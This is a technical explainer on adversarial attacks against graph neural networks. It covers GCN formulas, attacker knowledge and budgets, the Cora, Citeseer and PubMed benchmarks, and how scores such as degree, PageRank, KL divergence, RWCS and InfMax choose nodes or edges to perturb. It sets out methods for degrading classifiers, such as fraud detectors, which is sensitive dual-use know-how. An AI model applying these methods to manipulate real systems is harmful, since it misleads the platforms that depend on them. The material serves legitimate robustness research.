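# How attackers choose which nodes and edges to perturb in graph neural networks

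## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and the scores attackers compute

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are data made up of items (nodes) and links between them (edges). For each node, the GNN computes a vector, called a representation or embedding, by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. It then makes its prediction from that vector. GNNs are typically used to classify customers, proteins, social-media accounts or scientific papers. Because each prediction depends on the node's neighbours, an attacker can change the prediction for an account or a paper by adding a few false links, without altering the model.

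Such an attacker can usually make only a few changes and has an enormous number to choose from. Cora, a small graph of scientific papers, has 2,485 papers in its main connected part, which gives about 3.1 million pairs that a false link could join. Nobody can try every combination of even ten such links. Attackers therefore score each candidate node or edge and perturb those with the highest (or lowest) scores. Published scores range from a count of a node's edges to the output of a second model, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the one under attack.

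### Node classification on a citation graph

In Cora, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it contains, and it belongs to one of seven subject classes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a model on the words and citations of all 2,708 papers but the labels of only 140, 20 per class. They measured its accuracy on 1,000 other papers.

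The citations carry much of the information. A plain neural network that used only the words classified 55.1% of the test papers correctly. When Kipf and Welling added averaging over neighbours, which turns the network into a graph convolutional network (GCN), accuracy rose to 81.5%. On two other citation graphs, it rose from 46.5% to 70.3% (Citeseer) and from 71.4% to 79.0% (PubMed). Averaging helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. This property is called homophily; a graph whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes shows heterophily. An attacker can exploit the model's reliance on homophily by adding false citations to papers on other subjects, because the model averages over false citations just as it does over true ones.

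In this set-up, the training graph already includes the test papers, with their words and links but not their labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, call this the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the model receives the test nodes only after training. An attacker who changes a test paper's links in the transductive setting therefore also changes the training data.

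### The GCN rule and its linearised form

A GCN has few layers, usually two. Each layer averages every node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a nonlinear function, normally ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. The last layer replaces ReLU with softmax, which turns the outputs into class probabilities.

The averaging step is the one that attacks on edges exploit. For a node u it is

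h̄ᵤ = Σ hᵥ / √(dᵤdᵥ), summed over u's neighbours v and u itself,

where hᵥ is the current vector of node v, and dᵤ is the number of u's edges plus one. The extra one comes from a self-loop, an edge from each node to itself, which Kipf and Welling add so that a node's own features stay in the average. ("Average" is slightly loose, because the weights need not sum to one.)

A paper with three citations has dᵤ = 4, so its own features get the weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has dᵥ = 2 and gets 1/√8, or about 0.35, which is more than the paper's own features get. A neighbour with 99 links has dᵥ = 100 and gets 1/√400, or 0.05. The first neighbour therefore gets about seven times the weight of the second, and several attacks exploit this.

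In matrix form, let A be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and let X hold the features, one row per node. Add the self-loops to get Ã = A + I, put the degrees dᵤ on the diagonal of a matrix D̃, and write Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2). Each entry of Â is then one of the weights 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), and a two-layer GCN is

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₀ ) W₁ ),

where row u of Z gives the class probabilities of node u.

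ReLU makes this formula awkward for an attacker. The effect of one new edge depends on which hidden values happen to be positive, so there is no short expression for it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that most of a GCN's benefit came from the averaging, and removed the nonlinear function between the layers. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) goes through the two-layer case. Without ReLU the expression becomes Â Â X W₀ W₁, and since both weight matrices are free parameters, a single matrix W can replace their product. With L layers the result is

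Z = softmax( Âᴸ X W ).

This linearised GCN loses little accuracy on citation graphs. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it scored 81.0% on Cora against 81.4% for the full GCN, 71.9% against 70.9% on Citeseer, and 78.9% against 79.0% on PubMed. It does worse on some other tasks, such as predicting properties of molecules, where its error was 0.03 and more elaborate networks reached 0.01. For node classification, though, an attacker can use the linear formula as a close approximation of the real model.

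The formula separates the graph from the learned weights. The entry of Âᴸ in row u and column v says how strongly the original features of v bear on the output for u, whatever those features are. For two layers, when u and v share no edge, it equals

[Â²]ᵤᵥ = (1/√(dᵤdᵥ)) Σ 1/dₖ, summed over the nodes k that neighbour both.

If u and v each have a single edge, to a shared neighbor k with no other edges, then dᵤ = dᵥ = 2, dₖ = 3, and the entry is 1/6. If k instead has 99 edges in total, the entry drops to 1/200. A node more than two steps from u has no effect on u.

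In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) built their attack on the same separation. When the attacker changes only edges, the product X W stays constant, so they can compute a candidate edge's effect on one node by updating one row of Â². They also drop the softmax, which leaves the order of a node's class scores unchanged.

One variant of the GCN weights each neighbour by 1/dᵤ, which gives a true average that doesn't depend on the neighbour's own degree. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) uses this variant in its analysis because the matrix of weights also gives the step probabilities of a random walk on the graph.

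### What an attacker may change, and when

Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues in 2018, was the first attack on GNNs for graphs with node features, and later work adopted much of its terminology. A structure attack adds or removes edges, and a feature attack alters node features, for example by inserting a word into a paper's word list. Both kinds of change are called perturbations. Zügner and colleagues also distinguish the target, the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker leaves the target unchanged and perturbs other nodes, as a fraudster might use hijacked accounts to change how a platform classifies an account he does not control.

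The budget, written Δ, limits the total number of perturbations:

Σ |X − X′| + Σ |A − A′| ≤ Δ,

where the primed matrices describe the perturbed graph and each edge counts once. With yes-or-no features, an added edge, a removed edge and a changed word all cost one unit.

Studies set the budget in very different ways, so a damage figure means little without its budget. Zügner and colleagues allow two more changes than the target has edges. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) allows new edges equal to 5% of the graph's existing edges in its main tests, or 253 on Cora. Ma and colleagues limit the number of nodes the attacker may alter and exclude nodes above a certain degree, arguing that few attackers can take over a celebrity's account. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a budget of one change per target.

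Some studies also require that the changes escape notice. In Nettack, the attacker may change an edge only if the degrees of the perturbed graph remain consistent with those of the original under a statistical test. The attacker may add a word to a paper only if that word has appeared often enough alongside the paper's existing words. The attack still worked under these restrictions. When Zügner and colleagues lifted them, the words the attack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david", which had not occurred in any of those papers.

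Attacks also differ in when the attacker perturbs the graph. In an evasion attack, the model under attack, called the victim model, has already been trained on the clean graph, and the attacker perturbs the graph it uses to make predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker perturbs the graph before the victim trains on it. Poisoning is harder to formulate because each perturbation also changes what the model learns. The attacker looks for the graph that makes the model perform worst, even after the model has been trained as well as possible on that graph, so one optimisation is nested inside another. Zügner and colleagues avoid solving this nested problem by choosing perturbations against a model trained once on the clean graph. They then train a new model on the perturbed graph to see whether the damage persists.

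They describe poisoning as generally the more difficult attack, and in theory it is, but Ngo and colleagues did not find it less effective in their measurements. They ran seven attacks with a budget of one change against an undefended GCN. On Cora, all seven caused more misclassifications under poisoning than under evasion, by 0.7 to 4.8 percentage points, and on Citeseer six of the seven did. Part of the gap may be unrelated to the attacks, because the targets are nodes that the original model classified correctly, and a retrained model can get some of those wrong by chance.

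Finally, attackers choose between targeted attacks, which aim to change the predictions for chosen nodes, and untargeted attacks, which aim to lower accuracy over the whole graph. A targeted attacker ranks changes by their effect on one node, and can ignore most of the graph if the model is a two-layer GCN. An untargeted attacker favors changes whose effects add up, and has to avoid using the perturbation budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies.

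### What the attacker knows

Ngo and colleagues sort attackers into three groups. A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters, the data and the labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, so it trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels.

Other papers define grey-box and black-box attackers differently. For Chen and colleagues, a grey-box attacker might know only the victim model's architecture, and a black-box attacker may submit a limited number of queries and see the outputs. Ma and colleagues also call their setting black-box, but their attacker cannot query the model and has no access to its predictions, parameters or node representations. Hussain and colleagues avoid the terms and describe an "uninformed" attacker, who has only the adjacency matrix, with no features,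 labels or knowledge of the model. An attack that counts as black-box in one paper may therefore use information that another paper's black-box attacker lacks.

Much of the confusion arises because the terms mix knowledge of the model with knowledge of the dataset, which Chen and colleagues grade separately. Knowledge of the dataset often determines which scores an attacker can compute. For example, someone who has crawled a social network's public friendship links can count every account's friends but cannot compare private profiles.

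An attacker can succeed knowing only part of the graph. Zügner and colleagues restricted their attacker to a region around the target and trained the surrogate only on that region. Direct attacks still did substantial damage when the region covered only 10% of the graph. Influencer attacks needed more perturbations and a region covering about 75% of the graph.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the model's defence and designs the attack with it in mind. Most of the scores below come from attacks on undefended models, and a ranking that works well there can fail once a defender looks for the kind of edge it ranks highest.

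### How studies measure the damage

Papers on untargeted attacks usually report accuracy after attack, the share of test nodes that the victim classifies correctly on the perturbed graph. Hussain and colleagues measured it by training a GCN on each perturbed graph, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. As a control, they added 5% more edges between random pairs of nodes, which shows how far accuracy falls without a strategy for choosing edges. This lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 80.6% on Cora. On Citeseer, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.6%, which is within the spread between runs, so a drop of one percentage point there is weak evidence that a score works.

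The common measure for targeted attacks is the misclassification rate, the share of targets that the victim model misclassifies after the attack. Over a whole test set, this is one minus the accuracy. The rate can be above zero even without an attack, although researchers choose targets that some model classified correctly on the clean graph. In the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, the surrogate had classified every target correctly, but a GCN trained on the clean citation graph misclassified 10% of them. Any misclassification rate from a retrained model therefore includes some errors that the attack did not cause.

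The choice of target nodes also affects the result. Zügner and colleagues chose the 10 nodes that the surrogate classified most confidently, the 10 that it barely classified correctly, and 20 at random, and many later studies used the same method. Ngo and colleagues say this method can leave out high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack, and so make the attack look more effective than it is. They use 50 targets per experiment, including the 10 nodes with the highest degree and the 10 with the lowest.

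The classification margin measures how close a node is to being misclassified. It is the model's output for the true class minus its highest output for any other class. A node with class probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) whose true class is the first has a margin of 0.3. If an attack moves the probabilities to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), the margin becomes −0.05 and the node is misclassified. The margin also shows when an attack has brought a node closer to misclassification without changing its predicted class, which a count of errors misses.

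Many attacks work by raising a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Ma and colleagues analyse a loss that is zero for a correctly classified node and equals the size of the negative margin for a misclassified one. Pushing an already misclassified node further into error raises this loss without changing the misclassification rate. An attack can therefore raise the loss substantially but increase the misclassification rate less than expected, as Ma and colleagues found with their own first method.

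### Cora, Citeseer and PubMed

Most of the evidence comes from three citation graphs. Kipf and Welling list the sizes of the full graphs. Many attack studies keep only the largest connected component, which is the largest set of papers linked by chains of citations. The component sizes given here come from Hussain and colleagues.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Classes | Features | Largest component (nodes, edges) |
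|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | 7 | 1,433 | 2,485, 5,069 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 | 6 | 3,703 | 2,110, 3,668 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 | 3 | 500 | 19,717, 44,325 |

The average degree, twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, is low in all three graphs. An average Citeseer paper has fewer than three links, so its average includes fewer than four vectors, counting its self-loop. One false citation adds another vector, but adding one to a paper with 100 links would barely change its average. Results from these graphs apply mainly to sparsely connected nodes, and it would be risky to extend them to a dense social network.

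Cutting Citeseer down to its largest component removes more than a third of the papers and raises the average degree to about 3.5, so "Citeseer" can refer to slightly different graphs in different studies. Cora is also different from Cora-ML, a related graph with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges that Zügner and colleagues used in their experiments.

A percentage budget also allows more changes per node on denser graphs. On Polblogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs with an average degree of 27, 5% of the edges is 835, or about two for every three blogs. On Cora, it is one for every ten papers. In tests by Hussain and colleagues, adding edges at random at this rate lowered accuracy on Polblogs from 94.7% to 83.6%, several times the drop on Cora.

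### Scores that need only the graph

The scores in most common use differ first of all in the data they require.

| Score | What it measures | Data needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | number of a node's edges | graph | 0 upwards |
| PageRank | share of a random walk spent at a node | graph | 0 to 1 |
| Jaccard | overlap of two feature sets | features | 0 to 1 |
| Cosine | angle between two feature vectors | features | 0 to 1 if no feature is negative |
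| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | difference of two distributions, in one direction | distributions, such as a surrogate's predictions | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | difference of each distribution from their average | as for KL | 0 to 0.69 |
| Wasserstein | cost of turning one distribution into the other | as for KL, plus distances between classes | 0 to 1 if all classes are 1 apart |

Degree and PageRank are centralities, measures of how important a node is in the graph. The degree of a node is the number of its edges. (The GCN rule adds one for the self-loop, which leaves the ranking the same.)

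PageRank imagines a walker who moves at random through the graph. At each step, with probability c, usually 0.85, the walker follows a random edge from the current node; otherwise the walker jumps to a node picked at random from the whole graph. The PageRank of a node is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run. It satisfies

πᵤ = (1 − c)/N + c Σ πᵥ/kᵥ, summed over u's neighbours v,

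where N is the number of nodes and kᵥ the number of edges of v. A neighbour thus passes on its own importance in equal parts to everything it links to. To compute PageRank one starts with equal values and applies the formula until they settle.

Studies usually treat these citation graphs as undirected, and on undirected graphs PageRank stays close to degree. Without the random jumps, a walker on a connected graph would visit each node exactly in proportion to its degree. In a star with one hub and three outer nodes, the hub has half of all edge ends and a PageRank of 0.48, while each outer node has a sixth of the edge ends and a PageRank of 0.17. Large differences between attacks by degree and by PageRank would therefore be surprising. Ma and colleagues use a variant of PageRank in which the walker takes a fixed number of steps, one per GCN layer, and never jumps.

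Degree and PageRank take little time to compute. According to Hussain and colleagues, the time for degree grows in proportion to the number of edges, and PageRank multiplies this by the number of iterations, typically around 100. Two other centralities, closeness and betweenness, scale much worse. Closeness measures how near a node is to all others, and betweenness measures how many shortest paths run through it. They took 66 and 325 minutes, respectively, on PubMed, which is not large compared with social networks. Katz similarity and shortest-path distance, which compare two nodes by the paths between them, also need only the graph.

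### Scores that need node features

Jaccard and cosine similarity score pairs of nodes by comparing their features, which makes them suitable for choosing edges. Jaccard similarity is the number of features that both nodes have, divided by the number that at least one has. If one paper contains words {1, 2, 3} and another contains {3, 4}, they share one of four distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.25. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For the same papers, it is 1/√(3 × 2), or about 0.41. Gu, Li and Chen (2022) use both scores to filter out suspicious edges in *Are All Edges Necessary?* They note that Jaccard works only for yes-or-no features, whereas cosine also handles continuous ones.

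Cosine similarity is never lower than Jaccard similarity on yes-or-no features, and the two can rank candidates differently. Suppose a paper contains four words. One candidate contains all four and eleven others, and a second contains two of the four and two others. The second candidate has the higher Jaccard similarity (0.33 against 0.27), but the first has a slightly higher cosine similarity (0.52 against 0.50), because Jaccard penalises long word lists more heavily. An attacker who wants to link a paper to the most dissimilar one available may therefore pick a different partner depending on the formula.

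Neither score requires a model or any labels. They help an attacker only to the extent that features differ between classes, which an attacker without labels has to assume.

### Scores that compare predictions

The remaining scores compare two probability distributions. In an attack, these are usually the class probabilities that a surrogate predicts for two nodes, so the attacker needs to train the surrogate, which normally requires the graph, the features and some labels. Errors in the surrogate's predictions distort the score. Gu and colleagues compute KL on a surrogate's predictions to find suspicious edges, and they add a second KL term that compares the nodes' raw features to guard against poor predictions.

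For distributions p and q over the same classes, the KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

KL divergence is zero when the distributions p and q are equal, and it depends on their order, since KL(p‖q) generally differs from KL(q‖p). Gu and colleagues add the two directions. JS divergence is ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 is the average of the two distributions, and it is the same in both orders.

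The Wasserstein distance between p and q is based on moving probability between classes to turn p into q. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two classes, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. If every class is at distance 1 from every other, only the amount matters, and the result is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Equal distances make sense for subject classes because they have no natural order.

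These scores can rank two nodes differently by distance. Suppose a surrogate predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for node p, and the attacker wants to link p to the more distant of two candidates, q1 and q2. The surrogate predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for q1 and (0.65, 0.349, 0.001) for q2.

| Score | p and q1 | p and q2 | More distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from p to q | 0.208 | 0.367 | q2 |
| KL from q to p | 0.208 | 0.100 | q1 |
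| KL, both directions added | 0.416 | 0.467 | q2 |
| JS | 0.051 | 0.034 | q1 |
| Wasserstein, equal class distances | 0.30 | 0.099 | q1 |

Node q1 probably belongs to a different class from p, and q2 probably belongs to the same one. On a homophilous graph, a link to q1 should therefore move p's prediction towards the wrong class, while a link to q2 would, if anything, reinforce p's current prediction. But an attacker who ranks the nodes by KL from p to q chooses q2.

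The cause is the third class, to which p gives a probability of 0.1 and q2 only 0.001. That class alone contributes 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.461, to the KL divergence. This is more than the final total because the other two classes contribute slightly negative amounts. If the surrogate had predicted (0.65, 0.34, 0.01) for q2, a shift of less than one percentage point, KL would be 0.145 and q1 would rank as more distant. A trained classifier often gives unlikely classes probabilities near zero, and KL grows without limit as such a probability approaches zero, even though whether it is 0.01 or 0.001 is only weak evidence of a node's subject.

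JS cannot grow in this way because the average m is always at least half of p. The ratio pᵢ/mᵢ therefore never exceeds 2, and the divergence stays below ln 2, about 0.69. With equal distances between classes, Wasserstein distance has no logarithm and measures only how much probability has to move. Changing p to q1 moves 0.3 from the first class to the second, while changing p to q2 moves 0.099 from the third class to the other two in almost equal parts.

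The distance to q2 would change if the classes were not all equally far apart. If the three classes were arranged in a line, one unit apart, the probability moved from the third class to the first would travel two units, and the distance would be 0.149. Software that treats class numbers as positions on a line computes this version, so its result depends on the arbitrary order of the class numbers.

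An attacker cannot tell from even the better scores whether two nodes have the same predicted class. The predictions (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.49, 0.51, 0) favour different classes, yet their Wasserstein distance is only 0.02. An attacker with a surrogate can check the predicted classes directly and use the distance to rank only the candidates whose classes differ.

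## Choosing nodes by random-walk importance

An attacker who sees a graph but not the model can estimate which nodes' features affect the most predictions, because the averaging weights in a GCN depend only on the graph. In 2020, Ma and colleagues used this to rank nodes for an attacker who can edit the features of a few nodes but cannot query the model. The attack is untargeted and takes place after training. In the experiments, the attacker alters 1% of the nodes, or 27 papers on Cora, but cannot alter roughly the 10% of nodes with the most links. A stricter version excludes the top 30%.

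### One feature change for every node

The attacker has to decide which nodes to alter and how to alter them. Ma and colleagues studied the choice of nodes and kept the alteration fixed, so the attacker adds the same vector ε to the features of every chosen node. In a real attack, the attacker would choose ε using knowledge of what the model predicts, such as the fact that age matters for income.

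Cora's word features have no such obvious meaning, so Ma and colleagues used gradients in place of this knowledge. For each feature, they calculated how fast the loss rises as the feature increases and added this up over all nodes. They kept the 2% of features with the largest totals, 28 words on Cora, and shifted each by a fixed amount λ in the direction that raises the loss. The gradients came from the victim model. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) acknowledge in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* that this makes the earlier experiments not completely black-box. Ranking the nodes requires only the graph, but the damage figures are for an attacker who also has a good idea of which words to change.

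### From the loss to a column sum

Let M be the matrix of a random walk that, at each step, stays at the current node u or moves to one of its neighbours, all with equal probability. Each nonzero entry Mᵤᵥ is 1/dᵤ, where dᵤ counts u and its neighbours. The GCN variant that takes a true average uses these same weights. The entry [Mᴸ]ᵤᵥ is the probability that a walk from u is at v after L steps. In an L-layer network without ReLU, it is also the weight of v's original features in the output for u.

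Suppose the attacker adds ε to the features of node v. If ε is small, the total loss changes by approximately

Δᵥ ≈ Σ gᵤ · (Jᵤᵥ ε), summed over all nodes u.

Jᵤᵥ holds the derivatives of u's class scores with respect to v's features, so Jᵤᵥ ε is the shift in u's scores. The vector gᵤ holds the derivatives of u's loss with respect to those scores, so its dot product with the shift gives the change in loss.

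The attacker knows neither Jᵤᵥ nor gᵤ, so Ma and colleagues make an assumption about each. For Jᵤᵥ, they assume that every path through the network from an input to an output is open with the same probability ρ, independently of the others. A path is closed if a ReLU along it outputs zero. On average, Jᵤᵥ is then ρ [Mᴸ]ᵤᵥ W, where W is the product of the learned weight matrices.

The vector gᵤ depends on whether the model classifies u correctly. If it does, gᵤ is zero. If it does not, gᵤ has −1 for the true class, +1 for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. Ma and colleagues assume that labels follow the same distribution at every node, and that the chance of mistaking one class for another is also the same everywhere. The average of gᵤ is then a single vector c for the whole graph, and the expected change in loss becomes

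E[Δᵥ] = C Σ [Mᴸ]ᵤᵥ, summed over all nodes u, with C = ρ c · (W ε).

The attacker cannot compute C because it contains the model's weights. But C is the same for every node v, so if it is positive, the ranking depends only on the sum of the entries in column v of Mᴸ. Ma and colleagues call this method random walk column sum, or RWCS. The attacker computes the sum for every node below the degree limit and alters the nodes with the highest sums.

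In a one-layer network applied to a hub with four leaves, the hub averages five vectors, its own and those of the leaves, so its row of M contains 1/5 five times. Each leaf averages two vectors, its own and the hub's, with weight 1/2 each. The hub's column therefore sums to 1/5 + 4 × 1/2 = 2.2, and each leaf's column to 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.7. If one random walker starts at each of the five nodes, an average of 2.2 walkers are at the hub after one step.

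A node's score depends on its neighbours' links as well as its own. If each of the hub's four neighbours had nine further links, each neighbour would average eleven vectors, and the hub's score would fall to 1/5 + 4/11, or about 0.56. Nodes therefore have high RWCS scores when they have many neighbours and those neighbours have few other links.

Unlike PageRank, RWCS stops the walker after L steps and has no random jumps, so a node's score counts only its influence on nodes within L steps. In practice, the two methods give similar scores. In the star, RWCS with two steps gives 1.84 for the hub and 0.79 for each leaf. PageRank with the same self-loops and the usual damping factor of 0.85 gives 1.81 and 0.80, after multiplying by five to match the scale.

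### Why the loss rises and accuracy stops falling

Ma and colleagues tested the score on Citeseer by attacking a GCN with increasingly large feature changes. RWCS raised the loss almost in proportion to λ, as the derivation predicts, and much more than choosing nodes by degree or betweenness did. PageRank performed about the same as RWCS. Under both, accuracy soon levelled off while the loss kept rising.

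The derivation of the score partly explains this. Because gᵤ is zero for every correctly classified node, all of the predicted rise in loss comes from nodes that the model misclassifies before the attack. A larger feature change also makes the model misclassify some nodes it had classified correctly, but the derivation does not account for them.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found the same gap in white-box attacks on edges. On large graphs, the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class) often rose under attack although accuracy did not fall. When they attacked PubMed with a budget of 1% of its edges, much of the budget went to nodes already misclassified. Counting only correctly classified nodes in the loss made a greedy gradient attack more than three times as strong. The change barely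 helped another common attack, projected gradient descent, possibly because nodes kept moving back and forth across the decision boundary. For that attack, they use a loss that is steepest near the boundary and flattens on both sides, so the attacker concentrates on nodes that are easy to flip and pushes them well past the boundary.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the chosen nodes influencing the same targets. Suppose nodes A and B each influence the same 20 papers, node C influences 10 others, and altering one node is enough to flip a paper it influences. An attacker who ranks the nodes one at a time picks A and B and flips 20 papers, while picking A and C would flip 30. The attacker can't detect this mistake from the loss, which still rises when B is added because B pushes the same 20 papers further into error.

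This only applies if the feature change is strong. When it is weak, one altered neighbour may not be enough to change a paper's predicted class. The attacker then needs several that influence the same paper, so overlap is useful.

The effect is clearest on jumping knowledge networks (JKNets), GNNs that combine the representations from all their layers instead of using only the last. Those tested had seven layers, so a single altered node could affect papers up to seven citations away. The table gives percent accuracy on Cora, averaged over 40 random splits. JKNetConcat joins the layers' outputs end to end, and GC-RWCS is a corrected form of RWCS.

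| Nodes chosen by | GCN, top 10% excluded | JKNetConcat, top 10% excluded | JKNetConcat, top 30% excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| Degree | 78.2 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| Betweenness | 79.7 | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 | 59.1 |

Against JKNetConcat, choosing nodes by PageRank or RWCS does less damage than choosing them at random, and with the stricter degree limit the gap is about nine points. Overlap alone might not explain such a large gap, and another likely cause is that both scores are higher for nodes whose neighbours have few other links. Cora has 223 papers outside its main component, in small groups whose members cite only each other. The paper at the centre of such a group can score highly because random walks never leave the group, but altering it affects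 only a few papers. When the limit excludes the best-connected nodes, more of these centres probably reach the top of the ranking. Degree doesn't depend on the neighbours' other links, which may be why it works better here.

### The greedy correction

GC-RWCS, for greedily corrected RWCS, chooses nodes one at a time and discounts targets that earlier choices already influence. It works as follows.

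1. Compute Mᴸ, with L = 4 in the experiments. In each row, replace the 30 largest non-zero entries with 1 and everything else with 0. Row u now marks the 30 nodes with the most influence on u.
2. Add up the columns. A node's score is now the number of targets for which it is among the 30 most influential nodes.
3. Choose the highest-scoring node below the degree limit.
4. Remove the chosen node and its direct neighbours from the list of candidates, since neighbours tend to influence the same targets.
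5. Set to zero every row in which the chosen node had a 1. This treats those targets as already misclassified.
6. Recompute the scores and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

In the star with L = 1, the hub starts with a score of 5 and each leaf with 2. After the attacker chooses the hub, every row is zero, so adding a leaf would contribute nothing. Plain RWCS would still give each leaf a score of 0.7.

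The algorithm relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which adding a node to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. If the number of misclassified nodes is submodular and never falls as the attacker alters more nodes, choosing the best next node each time achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain. Ma and colleagues prove that the misclassification rate is approximately submodular under two main conditions. Sets of altered nodes that flip one target must also flip others, and the feature change must be strong enough that altering a single node from the set is usually sufficient. The specific steps of GC-RWCS, such as the cut-off at 30, are heuristics motivated by these conditions rather than derived from them.

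On JKNetConcat, GC-RWCS lowers Cora accuracy by 33.5 points, about twice the 17.4 points from random choice. The gain is much smaller on the two-layer GCN, where choosing nodes by degree lowers accuracy slightly more (to 78.2%, against 78.5% for GC-RWCS). On Citeseer, GC-RWCS beats degree on the GCN as well, lowering accuracy to 65.1% against 67.5% for degree. The attacker doesn't need to know how many layers the victim has, since varying L from 3 to 7 typically changed the results by less than two points.

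Ma and colleagues also tested the attack without gradients. They generated two random graphs of 3,000 nodes with ten features each, computed the labels from feature weights they had chosen, and told the attacker a couple of the features with large weights. On one graph, GC-RWCS lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0%, while choosing nodes by degree lowered it to 77.9%. On the other, the two methods performed about equally, at 77.5% and 77.4%. Ranking nodes from the graph thus works with a modest amount of real domain knowledge, but two synthetic graphs are weak evidence that the greedy correction helps in that case.

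### Choosing nodes as influence maximisation

A year later, Ma, Deng and Mei replaced the heuristics with a derivation that starts from the misclassification rate instead of the loss. They connected the attack to influence maximisation, a problem from the study of social networks. For example, a company might give a product to a few people, hoping that their recommendations will persuade as many others as possible to adopt it. In the linear threshold model of this process, each person adopts the product once the combined influence of friends who have it reaches that person's threshold.

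For the attack, Ma, Deng and Mei keep the assumption about ReLU but drop the one about labels. Averaged over open and closed paths, the network is linear, so the shift in u's class scores is proportional to the total weight of the altered nodes in u's output. Node u is therefore misclassified if

Σ [Mᴸ]ᵤᵥ > θᵤ, summed over the altered nodes v.

The threshold θᵤ is u's classification margin before the attack (on the raw class scores) divided by how much ε would reduce that margin if it reached u with full weight. If the margin is 0.3 and ε at full weight would reduce it by 10, the threshold is 0.03. The model then misclassifies u when the altered nodes make up more than 3% of u's weighted average. The left side of the inequality depends only on the graph, so the model affects only θᵤ.

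Two problems remain. The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, and even with known thresholds, finding the best set of nodes is NP-hard, which means that no fast exact method is known. Ma, Deng and Mei treat the thresholds as random. If F is their cumulative distribution function, the expected number of misclassified nodes is

Σ F( Σ [Mᴸ]ᵤᵥ ),

where the inner sum runs over the altered nodes v and the outer sum over all nodes u. This is submodular if F is concave for positive values, or equivalently if larger positive thresholds are never more likely than smaller ones. The attacker can then choose nodes greedily with the same 63% guarantee, although the guarantee applies to the expected number under the assumed distribution and not to the actual number.

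Each choice of distribution gives an attack. InfMax-Unif assumes that thresholds are spread evenly up to a maximum a. The attacker then maximises

Σ min( Σ [Mᴸ]ᵤᵥ, a ),

with the sums as before. Influence on a target counts only up to the cap a, which Ma, Deng and Mei set to 0.01. In the star, the hub scores 0.05 and each leaf 0.02, and after the hub is in the set, a leaf adds nothing. If a is so large that no target ever reaches the cap, the formula reduces to the sum of the altered nodes' column sums, which is RWCS. So RWCS amounts to assuming that further influence on the same target is always worth as much as the first. GC-RWCS without the removal of neighbours is also a special case, with the matrix of zeros and ones in place of Mᴸ and a cap of 1.

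InfMax-Norm assumes a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, so the value of extra influence declines gradually instead of dropping to zero at a cap. The first 0.01 of weight in a target's average provides 68% of the possible gain for that target, and the next 0.01 provides another 27%.

Ma, Deng and Mei also changed how they built ε. They trained 20 GCNs on each dataset, using data splits different from the victim's, and kept features whose average gradient had the same sign in at least 16 of them. From these they took the features with the largest gradients, again 2% of the total. The attacker no longer needs the victim's gradients but needs labels to train the 20 models, and a black-box attacker, as Ngo and colleagues define it, does not have labels. They also set λ to 10, but a word feature on Cora is either 0 or 1, so no real paper could have the features that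 this attack produces.

On PubMed, they attacked a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its accuracy was 85.2% before the attack. With the top 10% of nodes off limits, accuracy fell to 73.3% when they chose nodes by PageRank, 72.8% when they chose at random, 55.4% with GC-RWCS and 52.5% with InfMax-Norm. Both new rules beat every earlier method in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and degree limit. However, GC-RWCS had already achieved most of the improvement over random choice. The new rules usually added between one and five percentage points, and added nothing on Citeseer with a GCN and the 10% limit.

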